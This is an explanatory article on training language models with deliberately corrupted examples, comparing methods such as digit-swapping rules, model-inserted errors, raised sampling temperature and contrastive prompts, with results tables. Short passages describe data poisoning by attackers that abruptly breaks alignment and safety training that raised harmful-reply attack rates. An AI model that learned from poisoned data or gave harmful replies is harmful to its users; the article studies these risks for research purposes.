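# Training language models on deliberately corrupted examples, and whether the gains carry over to other tasks

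## What training on corrupted examples means

Training on corrupted examples is a way of improving a language model with text that someone has deliberately made worse. A developer takes a good answer, argument, proof or program (the clean example), damages it in a known way, and uses the damaged version (the corrupted example) in further training. Often the damage is a single inserted error, such as a wrong number, a swapped name or a step that does not follow. Natural errors, which people and models make unintentionally, may look quite different, so a model that learns to handle inserted errors may still miss them.

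In a small example problem, a buyer pays for six 4-dollar notebooks with a 50-dollar note. How much change is due?

| Clean example | Corrupted example |
|---|---|
| 6 × 4 = 24 | 6 × 4 = 28 |
| 50 − 24 = 26 | 50 − 28 = 22 |
| The change is 26 dollars. | The change is 22 dollars. |

The corrupted example contains one mistake, in its first line. The subtraction below it is correct but uses the wrong number from that line, so the answer is wrong too.

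A developer can use the corrupted solution in three ways. The first is to combine it with the clean solution in a preference pair, marking the clean one "chosen" and the corrupted one "rejected", and train the model to favour the chosen one. The second is to show the model only the corrupted solution and ask it to find or repair the error. Training then rewards the model for replying that 6 × 4 is 24, but not for saying that the subtraction is wrong. The third is to place "6 × 4 = 28" at the start of the model's own solution as a prefill, which is text the model must continue, and reward the model for still reaching the correct answer, 26.

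Comparisons can also be used to train a judge, a model that scores or compares answers, instead of the model that writes them. *Learning to Prefer Reliably* (2026) trains judges this way to compare answers about emotion. Its training data include 2,908 generated pairs with four controlled types of error, such as flipping the emotion or contradicting the evidence.

Some models can recover from a flawed start before anyone trains them to. Large reasoning models write out a chain of steps before they answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes such models recovering from injected mistakes and reaching the right answer without mentioning the mistakes. A correct answer after a flawed start is therefore weak evidence that the training worked, unless someone has also tested the untrained model.

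### The training methods, in outline

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers by making each next word of the example more probable. A developer should not use the corrupted solution as an example answer, because the model would learn that 6 × 4 is 28. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect data in coding, finance, health and law. Performance in the domain fell sharply when only 10 to 25% of the data was wrong. Developers using SFT therefore normally put the corrupted text in the question and the correction in the answer.

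Preference training needs both the chosen and the rejected answer. The older method starts with a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. It is trained to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. Developers have mostly trained reward models on human comparisons. The Anthropic dataset used in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), for example, holds 160,800 training pairs from conversations between people and an assistant. In the reinforcement learning (RL) stage that follows, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model (usually the model as it stood after SFT). Some RL needs no reward model because a few lines of code can check the answer, such as whether the change is 26 dollars.

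Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges these two stages into one. It takes a fixed set of preference pairs and raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, measured against the reference model (Xu, Ye and colleagues, *When Human Preferences Flip*, 2026). The update is larger when the model does not yet separate the two answers. DPO is simpler to run, but its pairs may contain mistakes that the model being trained would never make. RL uses on-policy answers, meaning those the model produces itself at that point in training. This difference matters a good deal for corrupted examples because they usually come from outside the model.

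### Why developers damage good text

The first advantage of corrupting examples deliberately is that whoever inserts the error knows which version is worse, and where, without paying a person to compare the two. Human comparisons are expensive and often wrong. *PORT* (2026), a paper on preference training with unreliable labels, cites studies estimating that 20 to 40% of the labels in commonly used datasets are wrong. Corrupting an example can take as little as one instruction to a model. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) gives a model a passage with its continuation and asks for a new continuation that closely resembles the old one but contains some factual inaccuracies or unsafe content.

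The second attraction is that damaging a good text is often easier than writing a better one, and often easier than noticing the damage. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) give a good measure of this gap in *Tampered ML*, though they built a test and didn't train any models on it. They reconstructed experiment proposals from published machine learning papers, then had a model plan one methodological flaw and edit it into a copy of each proposal. The median proposal is about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changes 2% of the text, or about twenty words. Models then saw each pair twice, in opposite orders, and picked the sounder proposal each time. Anthropic's Opus 5, one of the two strongest models in the test, chose the original both times on 77.9% of the pairs, where guessing would score 25%. When Opus 5 had to score each proposal alone, it gave the original a higher score on only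 68.8% of a sample of pairs, against 50% for guessing.

Those figures somewhat overstate the difficulty, because Ebadian and colleagues had already removed pairs that a panel of models found easy. However, results on a different kind of material were similar. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, where the two requests in each pair differed only in one faulty premise. The models caught the faulty premise in 49% of their responses and wrongly objected to the clean request in 0.55%.

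*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) seems to point the other way. It compared how well eight models answer questions with how well they judge critiques of answers, taking a much stronger model's verdicts as the truth. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model, answered 15.7% of the questions correctly, yet its verdicts on critiques matched the stronger model's 95.3% of the time. Judging a critique is probably easier than detecting damage in a corrupted text because the critique already points to where the error is supposed to be. Results from Ebadian and colleagues fit this reading. On a harder subset of their pairs, two models did better when they knew that one proposal contained a flaw, and better again when they knew what category of flaw to look for. So the advantage of damaging over detecting is largest when the detector has to search without hints.

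How well corruption works also depends on the subject. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that a manual check found the corruption process less effective for creative writing, and its main results cover only mathematics and code. This is unsurprising because a changed line in a story, unlike a wrong sum, may be no worse than the original. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) adds that a rejected answer need not be bad in itself. A fluent and factually correct answer may be rejected only because it has three bullet points or lacks a separator, and it might suit a related request well.

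An easy edit does not always make a proposal worse. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning checked a sample of the tampered proposals, and their verdicts implied that about 86% of the pairs in the benchmark were valid. In most of the remaining cases, the reviewers agreed that the edit had changed the method but did not agree that it had made the experiment clearly worse. Ebadian and colleagues also call the construction and validation costly, and most of the expense goes into checking that the edit had the intended effect.

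### Two other meanings of "corruption"

The same word has two other common uses in this literature, and both can mislead a reader who searches for the method.

A corrupted example, as the term is used here, has a text that is deliberately wrong and a label that is meant to be right. In the reverse case, the texts are intact but the label is wrong, as when an annotator gets tired or misreads an answer and marks the worse one as "chosen". Wrong labels do serious damage. Xu and colleagues flipped a set share of the labels in a preference dataset called HH Golden and trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on the result with ordinary DPO. With no added flips, the trained model distinguished chosen from rejected answers 98.9% of the time. With 40% of the labels flipped, it did so only 58.6% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

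The two senses overlap when an inserted error turns out to be harmless, because the developer has then labeled one answer as worse when it is not. The two answers are usually about equal in quality, so the bad label misleads the model less than one that ranks the worse answer higher. But a model trained on many such pairs learns to prefer something other than correctness.

The other use is poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful material into the training data so that the model will learn from it. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) reports that alignment can fail abruptly once the poisoned share of the data passes a threshold. A developer who trains on corrupted examples wants the model to learn to reject, repair or tolerate the corruption. Only testing can show whether it does, or whether it learns the harmful behavior an attacker would want.

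### Earlier forms of the idea

In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) at Facebook AI trained a model to reconstruct documents they had corrupted, an approach known as denoising. They did this during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, before training the model on any particular task. One part of the model read the corrupted document and another part wrote out the original, word by word. The researchers tried hiding words behind a mask symbol, deleting words, replacing whole stretches of text with a single mask so that the model also had to work out how much was missing, shuffling sentences, and rotating a document so that it began at a random point.

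The kind of corruption made a large difference. On a test of answering questions from Wikipedia paragraphs, the base-size model scored 90.8 out of 100 after training on masked stretches and 77.2 after training on rotated documents. A model that only predicted the next word scored 76.7, though it did best at predicting long free-form answers. Current work still uses denoising. *KItCAT* (2026) corrupts the input while training next-word models on new documents. All four of its variants beat ordinary next-word training on average, and moderate rates of corruption worked best.

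Mask symbols make corruption obvious, but work on summarisation moved towards believable errors. Summarisation models often stated things that the article did not contain. *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) altered reference summaries from news datasets to create negative examples. One altered summary changed the place where an emaciated owl was found from Flintshire to Bettisfield, which the article also named. Other negative examples came from a model that filled in masked names or rewrote the end of a summary. One set consisted of summaries that the system itself had produced with low confidence, so their errors were natural. Training combined the usual imitation of good summaries with contrastive learning, which pulled the model's internal representations of correct summaries together and pushed those of erroneous ones away.

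The gains were real but small. On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, an automatic score for factual consistency rose from 33.09 to 33.35 with the best negatives. Human judges saw a larger difference, rating the new summaries more factual than the baseline's in 31.3% of comparisons, less factual in 7.0%, and tied in the rest. The low-confidence summaries were among the best negatives on XSum, an early sign that a model may learn more from its own mistakes than from ones made up for training. For one of the two base models, contrastive learning got a higher automatic score in 12 of 14 comparisons than an objective that used the same negatives but simply lowered the probability of every word in a bad summary.

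A year later Wang, Ladhak and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Faithfulness by Augmenting Negative Summaries from Fake Documents*, argued that such negatives often failed to resemble real errors. Their method, CoFE, starts by corrupting the article rather than the summary. One model expands a correct summary into a fake article, inventing details, and a second model summarises the fake article, so that some of the invented details end up in the new summary. The model being trained does learn to imitate these bad summaries, but a code in front of each article specifies whether the summary should be faithful or unfaithful. In use, the developer supplies only the faithful code.

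Wang and colleagues also checked whether their deliberately bad summaries were in fact unfaithful. Annotators judged 19% of CoFE's negatives on XSum to be faithful, against 60% of CLIFF's low-confidence negatives. But the better negatives helped little, as people rated 68% of the finished summaries on XSum faithful for both methods, against 64% for ordinary training. On WikiHow, a set of how-to articles, CoFE scored 84% and ordinary training 87%. Adding data from a separate task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, raised CoFE to 88%. With 100 summaries per dataset, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

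BART also differs from these projects in that a single round of denoising served question answering, dialogue, summarisation and translation, after some further training for each. CLIFF and CoFE trained summarisers and tested them on summaries. Any later attempt to train on corrupted examples faces the same two questions. The first is whether the training improves the behaviour it targets, so that a model that has seen 6 × 4 = 28 makes or misses fewer such errors. The second is whether the gain extends to kinds of error, or whole tasks, that were not in the training data, which researchers call transfer.

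## Ways to make a corrupted example

Whether the training works and whether the gains transfer depend first on what the errors look like. Developers create these errors in five main ways. As a rough guide, the more tightly a developer controls an error, the less it resembles one a model would make on its own.

A slightly longer version of the notebook problem will serve for all five. A buyer takes six 4-dollar notebooks and an 11-dollar pen, and pays with a 50-dollar note. How much change is due? The clean solution has three steps:

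> Six notebooks cost 6 × 4 = 24 dollars. With the pen, the total is 24 + 11 = 35 dollars. The change is 50 − 35 = 15 dollars.

The damaged versions below are illustrations and do not come from any of the systems described.

### Altering the text by a rule

The simplest procedure needs only a clean text and a short program that changes digits, names or operators. *PORT*, a 2024 paper by Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid that happens to share its name with the 2026 paper on unreliable labels, uses about the plainest rule possible. The program replaces every digit in a reasoning step with a random digit from 0 to 9, leaves all other characters alone, and draws again if the result matches the original. The second step of the notebook solution might become:

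> With the pen, the total is 70 + 18 = 42 dollars.

This single step is the rejected answer, and the original second step is the chosen answer. They differ only in their digits. The prompt contains the question and the clean steps before the corrupted one.

A rule that changes the digits in a correct step takes almost no compute and can produce many corrupted steps from one. But the errors are often absurd. A model can reject 70 + 18 = 42 without reading the question, and few models would make that mistake themselves. The rule also can't corrupt a step without digits, and *PORT* leaves such steps out of its preference data.

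A rule that changes operators can produce better errors if the program also recalculates the later steps. The second step would become 24 − 11 = 13 and the last 50 − 13 = 37. The arithmetic is then correct, and the only mistake is subtracting the price of the pen instead of adding it, which a person might well do. Rules that change names need software that recognises names, and they can easily fail to make the answer wrong. For instance, if "pen" is replaced with "pencil" in the solution, the change is still 15 dollars.

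### Telling a model what error to insert

A capable model can make errors that no simple rule could. It needs the clean text and an instruction that states the kind of error, for example to overlook one item in the question and carry on as if nothing were missing:

> Six notebooks cost 6 × 4 = 24 dollars. That is the total, so the change is 50 − 24 = 26 dollars.

Every sum here is correct, so a reader can find the mistake only by checking against the question. Making each example this way takes at least one call to a model, and the model may not follow its instructions.

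*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes preference pairs for reward models by deciding which answer should be better before the second one is written. Usually, a model writes two answers and a judge then decides which is better, often wrongly. In RMBoost, a model writes a first answer, and the program chooses whether the second should be better or worse. The model then receives its first answer, that choice and a list of qualities, and writes a second answer to fit. For questions about Wikipedia passages, the list covers relevance and coherence, factuality and faithfulness, and completeness. The prompt for a worse answer tells the model to pick a few of these and do worse on them. Finally, a judge compares the two answers, and the program discards pairs where the judge disagrees with the intended order, which removed about a quarter of the pairs.

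Google's PaLM 2-L generated the pairs for three datasets that already had preference pairs of their own. In QA Feedback (14,982 training pairs) and TLDR, which consists of summaries of Reddit posts (92,534), the preferences came from people. In Ultra Feedback (33,897) they came from scores given by GPT-4. Shen and colleagues then trained four small reward models on the existing pairs, on the generated pairs, or on a mixture in which generated pairs made up 30 to 50%. They measured how often each reward model agreed with the dataset's own preferences about which of two test answers was better. The closest rival was *RLCD* by Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), which prompts for a good and a bad answer separately. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for the reward model built on Gemini-Nano-1:

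| Dataset | Existing pairs only | RMBoost pairs only | Existing and RMBoost | Existing and RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA Feedback | 63.67 | 61.33 | 67.97 | 64.06 |
| Ultra Feedback | 79.69 | 74.61 | 90.23 | 88.67 |
| TLDR | 74.61 | 71.48 | 77.34 | 76.56 |

The generated pairs therefore helped when added to the existing ones but worked poorly in their place. The jump of more than ten points on Ultra Feedback is unusual, as the other three reward models gained only about one to three points there. Too many generated pairs can also make a reward model worse, as happened in a pilot on QA Feedback with seven generated pairs for every human one.

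RMBoost's lead over RLCD is less certain. In the mixtures, it ranged from zero to 4.7 points. When the reward models trained on generated pairs alone, RLCD was slightly ahead in four of the twelve comparisons. The paper lists 1,272 test pairs for QA Feedback, but nearly all the accuracies for the two Gemini models are multiples of 1/256, which suggests they came from samples of 256 pairs. With samples that small, a gap of four points could be due to chance.

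Naming the qualities seems to matter. When Shen and colleagues replaced the list with general words such as "good" and "bad" response, accuracy on QA Feedback fell from 67.97% to 63.67%, no better than with human pairs alone. Dropping the judge's final check lowered accuracy by about one point at most. Another variant, the simplest form of corruption, took a good answer from the fine-tuning data and had the model generate only a worse one. This saved a step and did better than full RMBoost on two of the three datasets.

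RMBoost uses about 30% more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than RLCD, because its second prompt has to include the first answer. At April 2024 prices, generating the QA Feedback pairs cost $1.64 with GPT-3.5 and $41.42 with GPT-4, while the TLDR pairs cost $5.71 and $148.79. In both methods, as is typical of model-written pairs, the better answer tends to be longer, so a reward model can score well by favouring length.

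A developer who has a source document but no clean answers can have a model write both the clean and the corrupted answers. In *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, Padhi, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) split IBM's 46-page business conduct guidelines into 78 passages. A teacher model, Mixtral-8x7B, first judged whether a passage expressed any values. If it did, the model wrote a question, an answer faithful to the passage and an answer that contradicted it. This produced about 164,000 examples, or some 2,100 per passage, so many are probably near-repeats. The contradicting answers added little. Padhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on separate questions and answers drawn from the same document. That model won 60.3% of comparisons scored by a judge, and DPO on the contrasting answers raised its win rate to 61.5%. On the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, DPO lowered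 the win rate from 64.9% to 64.0%. Both changes are well inside the reported margins of 6 to 7 points.

### Changing the input

Instead of damaging the answer, a developer can change the question so that a good answer no longer fits. Suppose the buyer now pays with a 40-dollar note. The clean solution still ends with 50 − 35 = 15, which is wrong for the new question. A correct solution ends differently:

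> Six notebooks cost 6 × 4 = 24 dollars. With the pen, the total is 24 + 11 = 35 dollars. The change is 40 − 35 = 5 dollars.

The developer can now make two preference pairs from the same two solutions. For the 50-dollar question, the first solution is chosen and the second rejected. For the 40-dollar question, the roles are reversed. Each solution is chosen once and rejected once, so the model cannot use length, tone or fluency to tell which answer to prefer. None of the other procedures removes such shortcuts as cleanly.

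Changing the input also works when the input is a document. If a date in an article is changed, an accurate summary becomes inaccurate without being edited. Wang and colleagues also changed the input in CoFE by using fake articles, but a second model then had to write a bad summary from each one. In open-ended writing, the change might add a requirement to the request. For example, a good 300-word reply becomes a bad one if the user now asks for 50 words.

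This method requires a rewritten input and, for the full two-way design, a second good answer. A program can supply both if the problems come from a template. Otherwise a model has to write them, and its new solution may be wrong. The rewrite may also leave the answer unchanged. If the notebooks turn from red to blue, the old solution is still correct, and a pair that marks it as rejected is mislabelled. The task may also be too easy, because a model can learn to look for the number 40 in the answer without following the reasoning. The procedure gives no practice in repairing a faulty step, since each solution is sound for its own question.

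### Disturbing the model as it writes

A developer can also let a model make its own mistakes, under conditions that make them more frequent. One way is to raise the temperature. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. At a temperature of 1 it uses those probabilities unchanged, and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely tokens more often.

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, raised the temperature partway through mathematical solutions. They began with a model that had already learned to solve such problems and had it attempt the 15,000 or so training problems in GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems) until it had one right and one wrong solution to a problem. These made ordinary preference pairs. For the step-controlled pairs, the procedure takes a correct solution, keeps it up to a randomly chosen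 step, and has the same model continue from there at a raised temperature. It repeats this until a continuation reaches a wrong answer. If it kept only the first step of the notebook solution, the rest might read:

> The pen costs 11 − 4 = 7 dollars more, so the total is 24 + 7 = 31 dollars. The change is 50 − 31 = 19 dollars.

The DPO prompt contains the question and the correct step that was kept, so training compares only the two continuations. In an ordinary pair, DPO treats the whole wrong solution as rejected, including any correct steps.

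When Lu and colleagues raised the sampling temperature at once and kept it high, errors piled up until the model wrote garbled text, something like "the pen 24 of till ((dollars dollars 11", which is useless for teaching reasoning. They therefore started at 1.1 and added 0.05 with each step, up to a limit of 1.4, which made garbled text less frequent.

They tested the method on three models built on Mistral-7B, a small open model. For each one they also ran ordinary DPO with about the same number of pairs, roughly 30,000, so that more data could not explain a gain. The figures are percentages of test problems solved:

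| Starting model | Test | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO, equal data | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned by Lu and colleagues | GSM8K | 76.8 | 79.0 | 80.1 |
| | MATH | 43.2 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.7 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| | MATH | 28.2 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 78.1 | 78.3 | 80.4 |
| | MATH | 39.3 | 41.1 | 43.3 |

Step-Controlled DPO came first in every comparison, but some margins were tiny. The 0.3-point lead with MetaMath on GSM8K is four of the 1,319 test problems. The MathCoder comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the extra ordinary pairs made that model worse. Ordinary DPO on about 12,000 pairs reached 79.2% and 42.9%, which cuts the leads to 1.2 and 0.4 points. Lu and colleagues reported no error bars, citing the cost of training.

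They also trained a larger model, InternLM2-20B, and tested it on GSM8K, MATH and three sets of Chinese problems. Step-Controlled DPO beat ordinary DPO trained on the same amount of data on all five tests, by 0.3 to 1.0 points on four of them and by 4.4 on the fifth. It led in all eleven comparisons, most likely because it has a small real advantage, though the comparisons are not independent because they share much of their training data.

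The procedure requires several attempts per problem and a program that can check final answers. A wrong final answer does not show where the error is, so the first steps of the new continuation may be correct, and DPO pushes the model away from them too. Lu and colleagues found the method not very effective for solutions written purely in code.

The other kind of disturbance suits text that has to follow a source. Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *SCOPE*, mixed two models while writing, one of which had no access to the source. They first fine-tuned a model on half of a dataset of sources and reference texts. For each source in the other half, they then generated an unfaithful text token by token:

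- with probability 1 − α, the next token comes from the fine-tuned model, which reads the source and the text so far;
- with probability α, it comes from the original model before fine-tuning, which reads only the text so far.

The second model writes fluently but knows nothing of the source, so it contributes whatever usually follows such words. In the notebook problem the source is the question, and the result might be:

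> Six notebooks cost 6 × 4 = 24 dollars. With the school bag, the total is 24 + 18 = 42 dollars. The change is 50 − 42 = 8 dollars.

DPO then trains the fine-tuned model to prefer the reference text to the unfaithful one. The method needs no stronger model, human labels or outside tools, but generation requires running two models at once.

As with temperature, the usefulness of the text depends on the amount of noise. In one example, the model described a table row about Daniel Henry Chamberlain, the 76th governor of South Carolina, who took office in December 1874. With the noise level α at 0, the description was correct. At 0.2 he became the 19th and final governor, and at 0.5 the 7th, taking office in 1974. At 0.8 the text was about a discovery by a Japanese amateur astronomer. Duong and colleagues got the best results between 0.4 and 0.6. With less noise, the damaged texts were so close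 to good ones that DPO lowered the probability of both, and the trained model began to repeat itself. With more noise, the damaged texts were too easy to tell apart from the references, and the model learned very little.

The experiments covered seven datasets, although the paper gives the total as six. Four are for describing structured data such as tables, and three are for summarising. The table gives automatic faithfulness scores out of 100 for Llama-2-7B. Duong and colleagues adapted CLIFF, Cao and Wang's contrastive method, to the same model for comparison.

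| Dataset | Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | CLIFF | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo | describing Wikipedia tables | 46.4 | 46.7 | 51.9 |
| E2E | describing restaurants | 92.6 | 92.6 | 94.6 |
| FeTaQA | answering questions about tables | 39.1 | 39.7 | 43.0 |
| WebNLG | describing linked facts | 79.4 | 79.9 | 83.4 |
| SAMSum | summarising chats | 80.7 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
| XSum | summarising news | 56.3 | 57.5 | 65.1 |
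| PubMed | summarising medical studies | 46.9 | 45.6 | 58.2 |

Results for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B were mostly similar, but Llama-2-13B's score on E2E fell from 93.4 to 91.6. Duong and colleagues chose α using the same automatic scores, on separate validation data, so judgments from GPT-4 and human raters are stronger evidence. In GPT-4's comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning, SCOPE's texts won more often on every dataset, by 74.5% to 2.8% on PubMed but only 30.0% to 24.5% on FeTaQA. Five people compared 125 pairs of table descriptions from ToTTo. They found SCOPE's more faithful in 40.0% of cases and less faithful in 15.2%, with the rest tied.

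Part of the gain may come from copying. On XSum, Duong and colleagues noticed that SCOPE tends to quote the article directly, and a quoted sentence can hardly contradict its source. XSum's reference summaries are heavily reworded, and SCOPE's overlap with them fell from 34.9 to 27.6 on a standard measure. Duong and colleagues attribute the drop to the model avoiding irrelevant content. Copying could also contribute, so a developer who wants reworded summaries should check for it.

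### Asking for a worse answer

In the last procedure, nobody damages an existing text. The worse answer comes from a weaker model, or from a prompt that asks for something bad. *PORT* uses a weaker model as an alternative to its digit rule, giving it the question and the clean steps so far and taking whatever it writes next as the rejected step. A weak model solving the whole notebook problem might write:

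> 6 + 4 = 10 dollars for the notebooks. 10 + 11 = 21 dollars in total. The change is 50 − 21 = 29 dollars.

Using a weak model's solutions as the rejected examples is attractive because its mistakes are natural errors. But a weak model can also get an easy problem right, and without a check, its correct solution would be labeled as rejected.

In RLCD, an early and influential version of the idea, Yang and colleagues gave the same model two almost identical prompts, one asking for, say, a harmless reply and the other for a harmful one. They automatically labeled the reply to the first prompt as the preferred one. They wanted the prompts to differ as much as possible in the intended quality and as little as possible in everything else, so that the replies would not also differ in style. They wrote 16 pairs of phrases for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and three for the quality of story outlines,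 and generated replies to about 40,000 prompts for each task. They then trained a reward model on the pairs of replies and used it to train LLaMA-7B with RL.

In the main rival method to RLCD, a model wrote two replies to one prompt and then judged which was better. Yang and colleagues argued that such replies are often too similar for the judgment to mean much, and that a model would learn more from clearer pairs with more reliable labels. Human raters compared the two trained models, with each pair of average scores adding up to nine. When LLaMA-7B generated the training pairs, RLCD won by 5.88 to 3.12 on helpfulness and 5.62 to 3.38 on harmlessness. When the larger LLaMA-30B generated them, the scores were closer, at 4.51 to 4.49 and 4.71 to 4.29. The larger model was presumably better at judging similar replies, so the rival method's training data had fewer wrong labels.

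*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that contrasting prompts do not guarantee that the "good" reply is better, because models can misunderstand instructions and generation is partly random. It proposes having the model score each reply as well. The problem may be small with a strong model. When Shen and colleagues applied RMBoost's final check to RLCD's pairs, the judge rejected fewer than 5% of them, compared with about 25% of RMBoost's own pairs.

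The two replies are also written separately, so they can differ in many ways at once, and this fault is harder to fix. A weak model's solution to the notebook problem is wrong, but also terser than the clean one, so a model trained on such pairs may learn to prefer fuller sentences. This may not matter much for a broad quality such as harmlessness, since a harmful reply usually differs from a harmless one throughout. It matters more when the aim is to teach a model to notice one wrong number.

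### Which procedure suits which task

The choice of procedure depends mostly on whether there is a way to confirm that the corrupted example is worse than the original. The table is a judgement based on the evidence above, and none of these studies compared all five procedures on the same task.

| Procedure | Answers a program can check | Writing based on a source | Open-ended writing |
|---|---|---|---|
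| Rule | Good for cheap errors at a known place, but many are absurd | Good for names, dates and figures | Poor, as there is little for a rule to make wrong |
| Model told what error to insert | Good, especially for omissions and misreadings | Good for contradictions and missing points | Good if the instruction names the qualities and a judge checks the pair |
| Changed input | Good if the new answer is easy to work out | Good if the changed fact matters to the answer | Limited to requests with clear requirements |
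| Raised temperature | Good, with errors close to the model's own | Doubtful without a reliable check of faithfulness | Poor, as odd wording may be no worse |
| Mixing in a model without the source | Untested | Good, though the trained model may copy more | Poor, as there is no source to depart from |
| Weaker model or request for a worse answer | Usable if a program removes correct answers | Usable, but the answers may differ in style as well | Good for broad qualities such as harmlessness |

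## Checking that the corrupted version is worse for the intended reason

A developer who labels a corrupted example as the worse version assumes that the edit made it worse. The label is wrong if the edit changed nothing that matters or even improved the text. A model can still learn the wrong thing from a correctly labeled pair if the two versions differ in length or style, or if the inserted error is one that models don't make.

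### Edits that do no harm, or some good

A harmless edit, such as changing pen to pencil, is easiest to catch when a program can check the answers. The program drops the pair if both versions give the same answer. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which trains models to list what two narratives share and where they conflict, is stricter and requires every rejected answer to contain a particular type of error. If a small model has not produced such an answer, the program builds one by swapping in a wrong item from the same two narratives. If that also fails, the program leaves the example out of the training set.

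If no program can check that the corrupted version is worse, people or a judge model have to compare the two versions, preferably in both orders and without knowing which one was edited. In an audit of *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, the majority vote favored the intended version in 99.0% of pairs. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is a test set that pairs answers of about equal general quality, only one of which suits the particular user. A judge model that knew the user's requirements agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the 2,830 pairs. Both audits were checks of whether an answer meets known requirements, which is easier than deciding whether an edit has weakened an argument. The comparable figure for the tampered experiment proposals of Ebadian and colleagues was about 86%.

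An edit meant to corrupt a text can improve it if the original already had a fault. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1. One argument is meant to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

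In one critique, the objection is that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because reporting a belief makes no moral claim. Three experts rated the critique 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05. Another critique opens in almost the same words but places the hidden "ought" in the premise that all her beliefs are true. It received ratings of 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00. A model that tried to make the weak critique worse by changing which premise it attacks could turn it into the strong one, and the better text would be labeled "rejected".

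A judge might not notice that the corrupted version is worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the weak critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. A developer who discards every pair on which the judge disagrees with the label may also lose the subtle errors, which are probably the most useful ones. It is better to have a person check those pairs, though this is slow, since Cooper and colleagues took 5 to 15 minutes on average to rate a short critique.

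*RightDiff* (2026) offers a way to make a judge's decisions less hasty. A teacher model first lists the differences between two answers without saying which is better. It then writes criteria based on those differences without seeing the answers, which makes it less likely to invent criteria that justify a first impression.

### Differences in length and style

DPO rewards a model for distinguishing chosen from rejected answers by any means, so the model can use length as a shortcut, just as a reward model can.

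*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in safety training. The researchers trained six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, using 10,000 prompts and several sources of answers. In some datasets, the chosen answer came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or a human-labelled dataset, and the rejected answer from the model being trained. In others, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool. They then gave each trained model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o score the replies from 1 to 5. A score of 5, the most harmful, counted as a successful attack. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks for three of the data sources.

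| Model | GPT-4o's answer chosen, own answer rejected | Best and worst from eleven models | Best and worst of own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53 | 25 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 30 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 52 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 66 | 30 | 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66 | 39 | 29 |

Mixing data from several models made safety much worse and brought no consistent advantage on general tasks. In separate training runs on general prompts, average scores on five standard tests differed by at most two percentage points between data sources. These results hardly support the claim in the paper's abstract that data from several models improves performance on general tasks.

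Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the result to a shortcut. When GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, which they took as a sign that the model was learning to recognise GPT-4o's style instead of what makes an answer safe. To measure how easily chosen and rejected answers could be told apart, they trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a text, to label answers as chosen (1) or rejected (0). GPT-4o's answers scored close to 1 and the model's own close to 0, with almost no overlap. The scores overlapped much more when both answers came from the model.

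Across the six models and the various datasets, attacks succeeded least often after training on pairs that the classifier could separate moderately well, so harder pairs were not always better. If the two answers are too alike, the difference in safety may be too small to learn from, or the labels may contradict each other. Duong and colleagues similarly found that a middle range of noise levels worked best in SCOPE.

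Nobody has identified the shortcut. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried three corrections on pairs with human-chosen answers, where 51% of attacks had succeeded before any correction. The success rate was 49% after matching the average lengths, 60% after removing formatting marks, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores. With 100 requests, changes of this size could be due to chance.

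Wrong labels may also have contributed. When GPT-4o's answer is always chosen, the trained model's own answer is always rejected, even if it is a safe refusal. DPO would then push the model away from refusing. This would help explain why the pools did better, because a reward model compared those answers first. The advantage of a model's own answers over the eleven-model pool is less certain, since the pool did as well or better for all six models on a cruder keyword measure.

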